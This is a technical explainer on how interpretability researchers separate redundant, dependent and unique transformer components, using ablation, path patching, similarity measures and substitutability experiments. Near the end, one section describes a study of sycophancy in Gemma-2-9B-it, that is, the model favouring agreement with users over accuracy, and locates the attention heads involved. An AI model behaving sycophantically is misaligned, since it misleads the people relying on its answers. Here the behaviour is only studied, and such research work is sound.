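# Redundancy, dependency and unique contribution among neural network components

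## Redundant, dependent and unique components: the basic concepts

A neural network computes its output through many parts, some working in parallel and some feeding others. Two parts are redundant if they do the same work, so that either can make up for the loss of the other. One part depends on another if it needs what the other produces. A part makes a unique contribution if that contribution stays the same whatever state the other parts are in. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs and which parts perform them, have to distinguish these cases because their standard test of a part's importance is to remove it and measure how far performance falls. A part with a working duplicate scores close to zero on this test, even if it contributes a lot in normal operation.

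### Components and pathways in a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Every layer then adds further vectors to that one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back through another projection, so at the end:

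final residual stream = embedding + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs

A component is any part of the network that researchers can alter on its own, such as a single neuron. The main components are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each position in the text, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then moves information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP is a small network with one hidden layer of neurons that works on each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP,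 for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

Textbooks describe attention as stacking the results of all heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that the layer's output is the sum of separate head outputs. This makes it meaningful to remove one head while leaving the layer's other heads unchanged.

Components' outputs add together, but later components process the sum nonlinearly, through attention weights, neurons and layer normalisation (a rescaling step before each layer and before the unembedding). In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) bound how much a component's effect can depend on the state of everything that bypasses it. The dependence is at most the product of three quantities: how far a change of input moves the component's output, how far the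 same change moves the bypass, and how sharply the rest of the network curves between the two inputs. The dependence would be zero if everything downstream were linear up to a constant.

A pathway is a route from input to output through one or more components. For a one-layer model without MLPs, and leaving layer normalisation aside, Elhage and colleagues expand the product of the embedding, attention and unembedding matrices into a sum with one term per pathway. One term goes directly from embedding to unembedding and can only express which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each of the other terms passes through one head. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes a short pathway in larger models, in which the embedding of "Monday" passes through the first MLP, a single attention head and the unembedding to produce a high score for "Tuesday".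 Few pathways are this easy to isolate. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a pathway can go through one of 12 heads or skip attention, then go through the MLP or skip it. This gives 26 options per layer and nearly 10^17 pathways in total.

### Three ways to remove a component

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and recording what changes. Researchers disagree about what the replacement should be. The simplest choice is *zero ablation*, which sets the output to zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. Deleting that offset harms them for reasons unrelated to the information the component carries. Wang and colleagues also found the results of zero ablation noisy.

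*Mean ablation* replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set determines what is removed. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

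*Resample ablation*, also known as interchange intervention, replaces a component's output with its output on one other specific input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this method because it lets the researcher choose which piece of information to change. If the two prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", swapping outputs between them locates components that handle which leader the prompt names. It misses components that register that the answer is a country, because the prompts have that in common. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the objection of Chan and co-workers that replacing outputs with zeros or means pushes the model too far from activations it could actually have. A resampled value does occur on some real input, although its combination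 with the rest of the run may never occur.

### Noising and denoising

Resampling needs two prompts, a clean one on which the model shows the behaviour and a corrupted one on which it does not. Noising inserts a component's corrupted value into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary in that setting. Denoising inserts a component's clean value into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, that value alone was sufficient to restore it.

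Noising and denoising can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit (a set of components and connections that produces a given behaviour) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion, so noising finds every part. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already contains the results of everything before it, while restoring the head has no effect if the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. The effect measured by successfully denoising a component therefore includes the work of earlier components.

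### Direct and total effect

The *total effect* of a component is the change in the output when a researcher ablates it and every later component recomputes its output from the altered stream. The *direct effect* is what the component's output adds to the final scores without passing through later components.

Since the final residual stream is a sum, a direct effect needs no intervention. It is the dot product of the component's output with the unembedding vector of the right answer, minus the same product for a wrong answer. The final layer normalisation upsets the scale of these products somewhat. Wang and colleagues mostly measured direct effects by another method, path patching, which works as follows:

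1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed prompt, and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head held at its stored value, except the head under study, which takes its value from the changed prompt.
3. Recompute the MLPs in that run, take the resulting final residual stream, and compare its logits with the original ones.

Because step 3 recomputes the MLPs, their "direct" effect includes routes through MLPs and excludes only routes through other heads.

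Comparing the two effects shows how a component influences the output. If ablating component A changes the output, A may act only through a later component B, or it may write to the output directly while B reads from A and amplifies or cancels the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary ablation cannot distinguish these cases but path patching can, because A connects directly to the output only in the second.

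Some of these terms have different meanings in causal mediation analysis, the statistical theory behind these methods. There, the total effect is the effect of changing the entire input, and an indirect effect is the share that flows through one component. What Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect of a head is therefore, in the terms used here, the total effect of ablating it by noising.

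### Three toy networks

Redundancy, dependency and unique contribution are easiest to define on networks small enough to work out by hand. Take a network with two pathways, a and b, and an output of 1 when both are intact. The damage from an ablation is the fall in output, and the interaction between the pathways is

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing a − damage from removing b

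| Network | Rule | Damage without a | Damage without b | Damage without both | Interaction | Gain from restoring a alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | Output 1 if at least one pathway works | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| BOTH | Output 1 only if both pathways work | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| SUM | Each working pathway adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

EITHER is pure redundancy. Removing one pathway does no damage, but removing the remaining one then destroys the output. BOTH is pure dependency, because removing either pathway destroys the output and removing the other then has no further effect. In SUM, each pathway contributes 0.5 whether or not the other works, and this constant part of its effect is its unique contribution. The pathways in EITHER and BOTH have no unique contribution, because the effect of each is either 0 or 1 depending on whether the other works.

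The last column is denoising: both pathways start out removed and the researcher restores a. The column for damage without a is noising. The two are connected, since the damage from removing both equals the damage from removing b plus whatever a is still worth once b is gone. Putting that into the formula gives

interaction = effect of a with b removed − effect of a with b intact

In these networks, then, the interaction is the denoising effect minus the noising effect. Noising alone detects neither pathway of EITHER, and denoising alone detects neither pathway of BOTH. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the same sign convention as the table for the interaction between two components, but they reverse the subtraction when comparing one component with everything that bypasses it, so redundancy makes their single-component figure negative.

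Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, defined the same three structures as OR, AND and ADDER gates and looked for them in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections once by noising and once by denoising. They assigned connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. In AND gates, removing one connection had about as much effect as removing two. In OR gates, removing one had little effect, and in ADDER gates, removing two had much more effect than removing one. The OR result is weak confirmation, because connections were assigned to OR gates only if their effect under noising was too small for that search to find them. The classification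 also depends on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. If the noising search returns many more connections, some additive ones are misclassified as AND.

Averaging over prompts can hide these relations. Suppose a network behaves like EITHER on half its prompts and like BOTH on the other half. The average damage is then 0.5 without a, 0.5 without b and 1 without both. These values match the SUM row, although the pathways make no unique contribution on any prompt. An average interaction of zero can therefore result from either independence or two opposite relations that cancel.

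### Indirect object identification

The standard case for testing these ideas on a trained model is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject, which occurs twice. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the indirect object over the subject, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

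A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that carry out roughly this procedure. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
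| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, which also signals the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
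| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower the logits of those names |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally; many take over when the name movers are gone |

They worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find first the heads that write directly to the logits, then the heads that affect where those heads attend, and so on back to the early layers. At each stage they tested the proposed role separately. For instance, to test whether name movers copy names in general, they computed what each would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

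Much of this circuit is a chain, which resembles BOTH because the S-inhibition heads have nothing to pass on unless earlier heads have detected the repetition. Part of the circuit is also close to SUM. The S-inhibition heads transmit two signals, the repeated name's position and its identity. When Wang and colleagues scrambled or inverted each signal separately, adding a fixed amount for each (2.31 for position and 0.99 for identity) reproduced the logit difference with an average error of 7%.

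Wang and colleagues found the redundancy late, after noticing that most roles had several heads. To check that they had missed none, they ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, other heads had become the main writers of the answer. They labelled the eight strongest that belonged to no other group as backups, using a 2% cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Vaidvanathan and colleagues stress that scoring components one at a time would not have revealed these heads, because finding them required removing a whole group, and choosing that group required a hypothesis about what its members do.

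Their measurements of two single heads also show how much the effects can differ. Name mover 9.9 has one of the largest direct effects on the answer. Noising it, with later heads free to react, lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, while denoising it (restoring it alone in a corrupted run) raises the logit difference by 2.58. Induction head 5.5 shows the opposite pattern, with effects of 1.08 under noising and 0.02 under denoising. The name mover resembles a pathway in EITHER, and the induction head resembles one in BOTH. The gap between noising and denoising depends heavily on the corrupted prompt. Across all 144 heads, the two rankings correlated at 0.51 when that prompt contained three unrelated names and at 0.92 when it only swapped the names.

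### What "correlated components" can mean

Two components can be correlated in their activity. To measure this, a researcher runs the unaltered model on many prompts, records a property of each component, such as its output vector or where it attends, and computes how closely the two records agree. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review why such observations are weak evidence of what the model uses. Jain and Wallace constructed attention patterns that differed greatly from the learned ones but left a model's predictions unchanged, and Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often had little effect, while removing lightly attended ones was sometimes catastrophic.

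Components can also be correlated in their contributions to the output. This correlation is calculated from each component's direct effect, in logits, on every prompt. These effects are dot products computed from ordinary runs, so the method is again observational, but it measures a quantity closer to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues, for example, found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples between how strongly the name movers attended to a name and how far they wrote in that name's direction. That correlation is between activity and contribution within a head. If the contributions of two heads rise and fall together, the heads may be duplicates, but the correlation is equally consistent with two heads that respond to the same feature of the prompt and add separate halves of the answer.

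The remaining sense concerns whether one component's effect changes when an intervention removes another. Observing intact runs cannot establish this. On a prompt where both pathways work, a and b are both active and the output is 1 in EITHER, BOTH and SUM. Natural prompts on which only one pathway is active would help, but they also differ in other ways that may account for the output. Telling the networks apart requires running the same prompt four times, with the network intact, without a, without b and without both.

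Ablating one component at a time supplies three of the four measurements for a pair of components, A and B, but omits the one with both removed. Kadem and Zheng trace this omission to the assumption that removing A has the same effect whether or not B is present, which appears in Jacovi and Goldberg's influential formal account of faithful explanation. If the two components are redundant, ablating either one alone makes it look unimportant, and only ablating both corrects that impression.

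The number of possible joint ablations grows quickly, however. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone form about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample to check whether their circuit was complete. They removed each subset from the circuit, with all heads outside the circuit mean-ablated, and from the full model, then compared the two logit differences. The gaps were small for random subsets and whole groups of heads. Subsets that a greedy search assembled head by head, usually mixing several groups, produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact logit difference, so heads outside the circuit contribute substantially when certain combinations of circuit heads are removed.

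## Correlated activity, and whether similar components can replace each other

Correlated activity is the easiest evidence of redundancy to collect, because it requires no intervention and one set of recordings covers every pair of components. Using it as evidence assumes that components with similar activity perform the same function and could therefore replace each other.

### Four measures of similarity

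*Pearson correlation* compares two series of single numbers. If x_t and y_t are the activations of two neurons on token t, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all tokens, then

r = Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √[ Σ (x_t − x̄)² · Σ (y_t − ȳ)² ]

The result lies between −1 and 1. Scale and offset drop out, so a neuron that varies between 0 and 0.01 can correlate perfectly with one that varies between 0 and 100. The formula also registers only straight-line relations. If y = x² and x is spread evenly around zero, r is 0 although x fully determines y. (Mutual information would detect that relation.)

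*Cosine similarity* compares two vectors, for instance the outputs c_i and c_j that two heads add to the residual stream on one input:

cos(c_i, c_j) = c_i · c_j / (‖c_i‖ ‖c_j‖)

The lengths of the vectors cancel out. All directions in the stream count equally, including directions that no later component reads.

*Attention-map similarity* compares where two heads attend. A common version puts each head's attention weights, from every position to every other, into one vector and takes the cosine between the two heads' vectors. It doesn't measure what the heads do with the tokens they attend to. In the IOI circuit, for example, name movers and negative name movers both attend to names but have opposite effects on the logits.

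*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares whole layers. Let X be a matrix with one row per token and one column per neuron of the first layer, and let Y be the same for the second layer. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron of one layer and every neuron of the other. With a single neuron on each side, CKA equals r². Rotating one layer's space leaves CKA unchanged, so two layers can score a perfect 1 even if no neuron in the first resembles any neuron in the second. A later component fitted to the original layer could do nothing useful with the rotated copy. Directions with high variance also dominate the score, so a layer could lose a low-variance direction that carries the answer and still look almost the same.

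### Correlation without replacement

None of the four formulas accounts for how the rest of the network uses the activity. Suppose that in each of the toy networks EITHER, BOTH and SUM, both pathways are on for the same half of the prompts and off for the other half. Their activity then correlates at exactly 1, and the recordings from all three networks are identical, although the pathways are redundant in EITHER, dependent in BOTH and independent in SUM.

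High correlation does not require any link between the two components either. Let an earlier component produce a signal s, and let a and b each equal s plus independent noise of their own. The correlation between a and b is then

r = variance of s / (variance of s + variance of the noise)

When the noise has a quarter of the signal's variance, the correlation r between a and b is 0.8, but deleting a leaves b unchanged. Both depend on s, which statisticians call a common cause. Transformers have many common causes because all components read from the same stream and respond to the same tokens and positions. Two heads in the same layer can't affect each other within a single pass, so any systematic correlation between them must come from an earlier common cause.

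Redundant components can also show no correlation. A reserve pathway that switches on only after another has failed is inactive on every ordinary prompt. Because its activity never varies, r is undefined, and recording more ordinary prompts would not reveal that it can replace the other pathway.

### Correlation clustering in BERT and XLNet

Correlation was nevertheless an early basis for claims about how much of a transformer is redundant. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, studied BERT and XLNet, two language models of that period. They used "neuron" for a single coordinate of a layer's output vector, so their neurons are coordinates of the residual stream and not hidden units of an MLP. Each model has 768 of them in each of 13 layers (counting the embedding), or 9,984 in total. The procedure had four steps:

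1. Record every neuron on about 44,000 tokens of English text.
2. Compute r for every pair and convert it to a distance, 1 − |r|, so that strongly opposed neurons also count as close.
3. Merge neurons into clusters as long as the average distance between the merged groups stays below a threshold.
4. Keep one random neuron per cluster, train a simple classifier on the kept neurons for each of 11 language tasks, and compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on all neurons.

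Dalvi and colleagues found that, at a clustering threshold of 0.7, they could remove 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's while maintaining average accuracy, and they counted the removed neurons as redundant. At a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers. Neighbouring layers as a whole were also highly similar when measured with CKA, except for the last two. The paper treats high similarity as a sign of redundancy.

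The 85% figure depends on a loose notion of similarity. A distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, at which one neuron accounts for 9% of the other's variance, so the two are far from duplicates. Accuracy may have survived more because a few neurons are enough for the classifiers. When Dalvi and colleagues selected neurons for each task separately, between 10 and 750 were enough for 97% of full performance, though they say that they also count irrelevant neurons as redundant in this second analysis. Neighbouring layers are similar partly because of the architecture, in which each layer adds to the vector it receives and leaves most of it intact.

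A more basic problem is that the experiment removed neurons only from the classifier's input, while BERT and XLNet still computed all their layers as usual. The result shows that information about parts of speech, for example, can be read from many places in the network. Testing whether BERT's own later layers would still work without the discarded neurons requires intervening on BERT itself.

### Silencing one head and rescaling another

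Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, tested replacement by intervening on attention heads. (This is a different group from Chen, Yang and colleagues, who sorted GPT-2 small's connections into gates.) Their measure, Conditional Functional Substitutability or CFS, applies to two heads i and j in the same layer and to one input at a time:

1. Run the intact network and store its output distribution.
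2. Silence head i and measure how far the output distribution moves, usually as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Call this D_drop.
3. Keep i silent, multiply the output of head j by a factor α, and try many values of α. Call the smallest remaining divergence D*.

The substitutability of i by j is the share of the damage that step 3 recovers:

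S(i→j) = 1 − D* / D_drop

A value of 1 means complete recovery. The lowest possible value is 0, because α = 1 leaves j unchanged and so cannot make the result worse. Later layers recompute throughout, so D_drop is a total effect. Chen and colleagues skip inputs on which silencing i changes the output by less than 0.00001, because dividing by such a small number gives unstable results.

A network might output two scores, with head i adding 2 to the first and head j adding 1 to each. In this example, we use the squared distance between old and new scores instead of the KL divergence. Silencing i lowers the first score by 2, so D_drop is 4. Doubling j then adds 1 to each score, leaving the first 1 too low and the second 1 too high, for a distance of 1² + 1² = 2. Tripling j instead restores the first score but leaves the second 2 too high, for a distance of 4. The best α is therefore 2, and S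 = 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

In this example S equals the squared cosine between the two heads' outputs. This would hold in general if the rest of the network passed on all directions with equal weight and the search range for α were wide enough, but trained networks do not weight all directions equally. Suppose head i writes the vector (1, 10), head j writes (1, −10), and later components read only the first number. The cosine is −0.98, yet doubling j's output replaces i perfectly. If j writes (0, 10) instead, the cosine rises to 0.995, but rescaling j recovers none of i's effect.

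CFS addresses replacement more directly than any similarity measure, but it does not measure redundancy as the toy networks define it. In SUM, silencing pathway a and doubling b restores the full output, so S is 1 even though the two pathways are not redundant. In EITHER, the only purely redundant network, silencing a does no damage, so CFS excludes it. In BOTH, S is 0. A high S therefore means that a researcher could make up for the loss of i by turning j up or down by the right amount, though the network may never make that adjustment itself.

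### Similarity compared with substitutability

Chen and colleagues compared CFS with the usual similarity measures in a 12-layer vision transformer, a model that classifies images by processing small patches instead of tokens. They used 12 images and silenced six heads per layer. For each silenced head, they ranked five candidate substitutes by S and by each of the usual measures, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the S ranking and each of the others. The averages cover 861 rankings.

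| Candidates ranked by | Mean rank correlation with S |
|---|---|
| Taylor importance | 0.239 |
| Attention-map similarity | 0.018 |
| Cosine of outputs | 0.009 |
| Closeness of outputs (distance) | 0.000 |
| Cosine of parameters | −0.005 |
| Size of output | −0.013 |

Taylor importance uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if a head's output shrank. It scores each head individually, without comparing it to the silenced head. It probably does better because rescaling an influential head changes the output more, and so can cancel more of the damage.

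With only five items to rank, a single rank correlation varies by about 0.5 by chance. An average over 861 independent rankings would have a standard error of about 0.017. The real uncertainty is larger because the rankings come from 12 images, so all the values below Taylor's are compatible with zero. The test slightly disadvantages the cosine. A head that writes in the opposite direction to i comes last in a ranking by cosine, but it can be a good substitute because turning it down has much the same effect as turning i up. A ranking by squared cosine might have done better. The paper gives no formula for attention-map similarity, so it is unclear how well the 0.018 would hold for other versions of that measure.

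A further experiment suggests activity does contain some usable information. In DeiT-S, another small vision transformer, Chen and colleagues trained predictors to pick the best substitute from recordings of the intact network. Predictors given the residual stream, the attention scores or the heads' outputs recovered 22.0% to 22.5% of the damage. Picking by Taylor importance recovered 23.2%, and the best possible choice recovered 32.3%. A predictor that was also given the output's sensitivity to each head recovered 26.4%, so information about downstream effects was more useful than any of the recordings alone.

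Much of S comes from adjusting α. In the 12-image experiment, choosing the best of five substitutes for each input and then tuning α recovered 37% of the damage on average. With the same tuning, substitutes chosen at random, by distance, by Taylor importance or once for all inputs recovered between 20% and 26%. An almost arbitrary head can therefore produce more than half of the effect if α is tuned separately for each image.

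### Dependence on the input and on direction

If two heads were stable duplicates, each could replace the other on every input. Chen and colleagues looked for such pairs using 32 images and 72 silenced heads, with five candidate substitutes for each head. For the median head, the candidate that was most often the best substitute was best on only 31% of images. If the best candidate were chosen at random for each image, this figure would be roughly 30%. On average, 4.97 of the five candidates were best on at least one image.

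The ranking was stable when the image stayed nearly the same, so this variation is not measurement noise. The best substitute was the same in 83% of cases after a mild change of colour and in 50% after a horizontal flip. Between different images it was the same in 17%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. The full sets of S values still correlated at 0.33 between different images, so some heads are generally better substitutes than others. But no head had a fixed best substitute, and similarity averaged over a dataset cannot capture a relation that changes with each image.

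Replacement also differs from similarity in that it need not be symmetric. Across 5,760 pairs of heads, S(i→j) and S(j→i) differed by a median of 0.08, and by more than 0.18 for a quarter of the pairs. Strongly one-sided pairs were rare. In 3.9% of pairs, one head recovered more than a tenth of the other's damage, while the other recovered none of the first's.

All these comparisons are between heads in the same layer, so they miss many of the replacements that matter in practice. For example, six of the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small are in later layers than name mover 9.9, so CFS as defined would never pair them with it.

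### Removing several heads from one layer

Even if each head has a good substitute, the heads left after removing several may not replace them all well, because two removed heads may need the same substitute. To find out how much a layer can lose, Chen and colleagues tested the last layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 heads per layer. They tried every way of keeping three, six or nine heads on each of 448 images, for a total of 611,072 runs. For each image, they compared the subset whose output stayed closest to the intact model's with the subset that Taylor importance selects.

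| Heads kept | KL divergence, best subset | KL divergence, Taylor | Same prediction as intact model, best subset | Same prediction, Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| 6 of 12 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 99.6% | 95.8% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 99.6% | 98.4% |

The best subset reduced the divergence by 62% to 81%. It was guaranteed to do at least as well as Taylor's choice, because the search scored up to 924 subsets per image, including Taylor's, and kept the best one. The search also did not use S. The comparison shows how much choosing heads jointly can improve on ranking them individually, at least in one layer with the rest of the network intact.

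Some of that improvement is possible without trying every subset. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to predict S from the residual stream just before the layer and to choose which heads to keep for each image. On the 448 test images, its choices had 43% to 49% lower divergence than Taylor's, but the differences in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. Training it on joint removals as well reduced the divergence further, from 0.0315 to 0.0281 with six heads kept, which confirms that pairwise values don't fully capture the effect of removing several heads together. The current implementation still computes the unused heads, so it saves no running time.

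### Substitutability in larger models

Chen and colleagues also measured how S changes with model size. For each head, they recorded the highest S from any other head in the layer. Larger models have more heads per layer, and the maximum tends to rise with the number of candidates, so they also calculated the expected maximum for just two candidates.

| Models compared | Best of all heads in the layer | Best of two |
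|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, 5.7 million to 304 million parameters | 0.338 → 0.603 | 0.338 → 0.374 |
| BERT, 4.4 million to 335 million | 0.013 → 0.180 | 0.013 → 0.069 |
| Qwen2.5 language models, 1.5 billion to 14 billion | 0.273 → 0.443 | 0.162 → 0.275 |
| GPT-2-style models, width 576 to 1,152 | 0.188 → 0.252 | 0.114 → 0.133 |
| GPT-2-style models, 9 to 18 layers | 0.241 → 0.215 | 0.126 → 0.133 |
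| GPT-2-style models of equal size, 6 to 24 heads per layer | 0.201 → 0.258 | 0.141 → 0.137 |

Most of the increase disappears in the vision transformers once the number of candidates is fixed, but not in Qwen2.5, so the pairs themselves became better substitutes in that model. Depth had little effect on substitutability, which was almost the same in the 12-layer and 18-layer models even though the 18-layer model predicted text better.

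Chen and colleagues propose that this helps to explain diminishing returns from scale, because part of the added capacity would duplicate existing functions. In the three GPT-2-style models of equal size, more substitutability went with slightly worse predictions, but the loss rose only from 3.571 to 3.578. Chen and colleagues also caution that changing the number of heads alters the architecture in other ways. The SUM network suggests that a larger model could instead spread one contribution over more heads, each adding a separate part, which would raise S without any duplication. The language-model figures for BERT and Qwen2.5 come from 32 texts each, and those for the pretrained vision transformers come from the last layer alone.

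### "Regulatory" heads in single-cell models

Researchers have also used attention maps to assign functions to heads, only for ablation to fail to confirm those functions. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells, with genes in place of words. Some biologists take a strong attention weight between two genes as evidence that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, found that attention in both models correlated with how closely two genes' activity rises and falls together (0.31 to 0.42) but not with known regulatory relations (about 0). This common-cause problem arises in the biology itself, because two genes controlled by a third will vary together even if neither regulates the other.

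Kendiukhov then ranked all 324 heads of a large Geneformer model by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs, and zeroed the top-ranked heads. The test used attention to predict which genes change after an experiment suppresses a given gene. The score is the probability that an affected gene ranks above an unaffected one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Heads zeroed | Score |
|---|---|
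| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 "regulatory" | 0.704 |
| Top 20 "regulatory" | 0.703 |
| Top 50 "regulatory" | 0.701 |
| 20 random | 0.697 |

Only the loss from the random heads was statistically significant. Kendiukhov calls the pattern distributed redundancy and concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

The second conclusion is shaky because the random controls varied. In the first round of ablations, two of the three also produced no significant loss. Several of the other null results may follow from how the test works. The intact score of 0.704 is the same as the score for attention in layer 13. If the test takes its predictions from that layer, nothing computed later can affect them. Consistent with this, zeroing all heads in layer 14 or the MLPs of layers 13 to 15 left the score at exactly 0.704, while zeroing the MLP of the earlier layer 8 lowered it by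 0.005. The match with known regulation is also strongest in late layers, so some of the top-ranked heads may come too late to influence the result.

Removing 50 heads without loss also doesn't show that those 50 are redundant with one another. If they backed up only one another, removing them all would have lowered the score, just as removing both pathways of EITHER destroys its output. Either the other 274 heads can make up for their loss, or the 50 contribute nothing to this score. They do affect the model, because zeroing them moved its logits 23 times as far as zeroing 50 random heads. The score is a weak test of regulatory knowledge, because gene-level statistics such as average activity and variance reached 0.895 on their own, and adding attention changed that by −0.0004. Kendiukhov acknowledges that no positive control shows the test could detect real regulatory structure. The experiment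 does support the narrower claim that a head's resemblance to known biology is no evidence that the prediction depends on that head.

### Attention and ablation in a study of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, made a similar comparison in the language model Gemma-2-9B-it while studying sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy. The model responded to 948 situations involving social pressure, each time with instructions to play either a neutral character or an agreeable one who was warm, ingratiating or afraid of conflict. For 96 heads in six layers, they recorded six properties, including how widely the head spreads its attention, how much of it goes to the description of the character, and how large the head's output is. They also ablated every head.

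Head 12 of layer 26 redirected its attention more than any other head when the character was agreeable, but removing the head barely changed the output. Jain and colleagues conclude that the shift in attention resulted from information already in the residual stream and did not drive the behaviour, as would be expected if the shift and the behaviour had a common cause.

Jain and colleagues present head 7 of layer 30 as the reverse case. It was not unusual on any of the six attention properties, but it had the highest "specificity" of all heads, between 13 and 23. Specificity is the damage from zeroing a head divided by the damage from replacing its output with its average. A high ratio means that substituting the average does little damage compared with zeroing, so the head may mainly supply a constant offset. Zero ablation has the known weakness of removing that offset too. Jain and colleagues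 instead interpret a high ratio as a sign that the head carries information its average cannot replace. Better evidence that the head matters for sycophancy is that zeroing it disrupted the warm character 2.34 times as much as the other two on average. The case shows that removing a head can have an effect even when its attention map looks ordinary, but it does not show that this head is central to the behaviour.

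Heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 seem better candidates for duplicates, because each has similar effects across all three agreeable characters, but the results of zeroing them with the warm character don't fit Jain and colleagues' description of the pair as strongly redundant. Zeroing both moved the output by 0.004, while the effects of zeroing each separately sum to 0.019. The interaction formula gives 0.004 − 0.019 = −0.015, and redundancy would make this value positive. The joint damage is smaller than the damage from at least one of the heads alone, so removing one head must undo part of the damage from removing the other. This is expected when two heads push the output in opposite directions.

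## Contributions that add up or cancel at the output

Researchers also compare what each component adds to the logits, because similar activity does not show whether two components favour the same answer. The standard method, direct logit attribution, computes every component's direct effect from one ordinary forward pass.

### Direct logit attribution step by step

The logit difference is almost a plain sum over components. The complication is the final normalisation, which in GPT-2 subtracts the average of the stream's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation s, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Researchers can apply the subtraction and the gains to each component separately. But s depends on all components at once, so they compute it from the intact run and then treat it as a constant. The procedure for one prompt is:

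1. Run the model and store every component's output at the last position, together with s.
2. Subtract from each output the average of its own coordinates, divide by s, and multiply by the gains.
3. Take the dot product of the result with u_right − u_wrong, the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two answers.

The contributions of all components, the embedding and any bias terms add up to the model's logit difference. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the same decomposition for the logit of a single word, in a model whose normalisation rescales the residual stream without subtracting the average.

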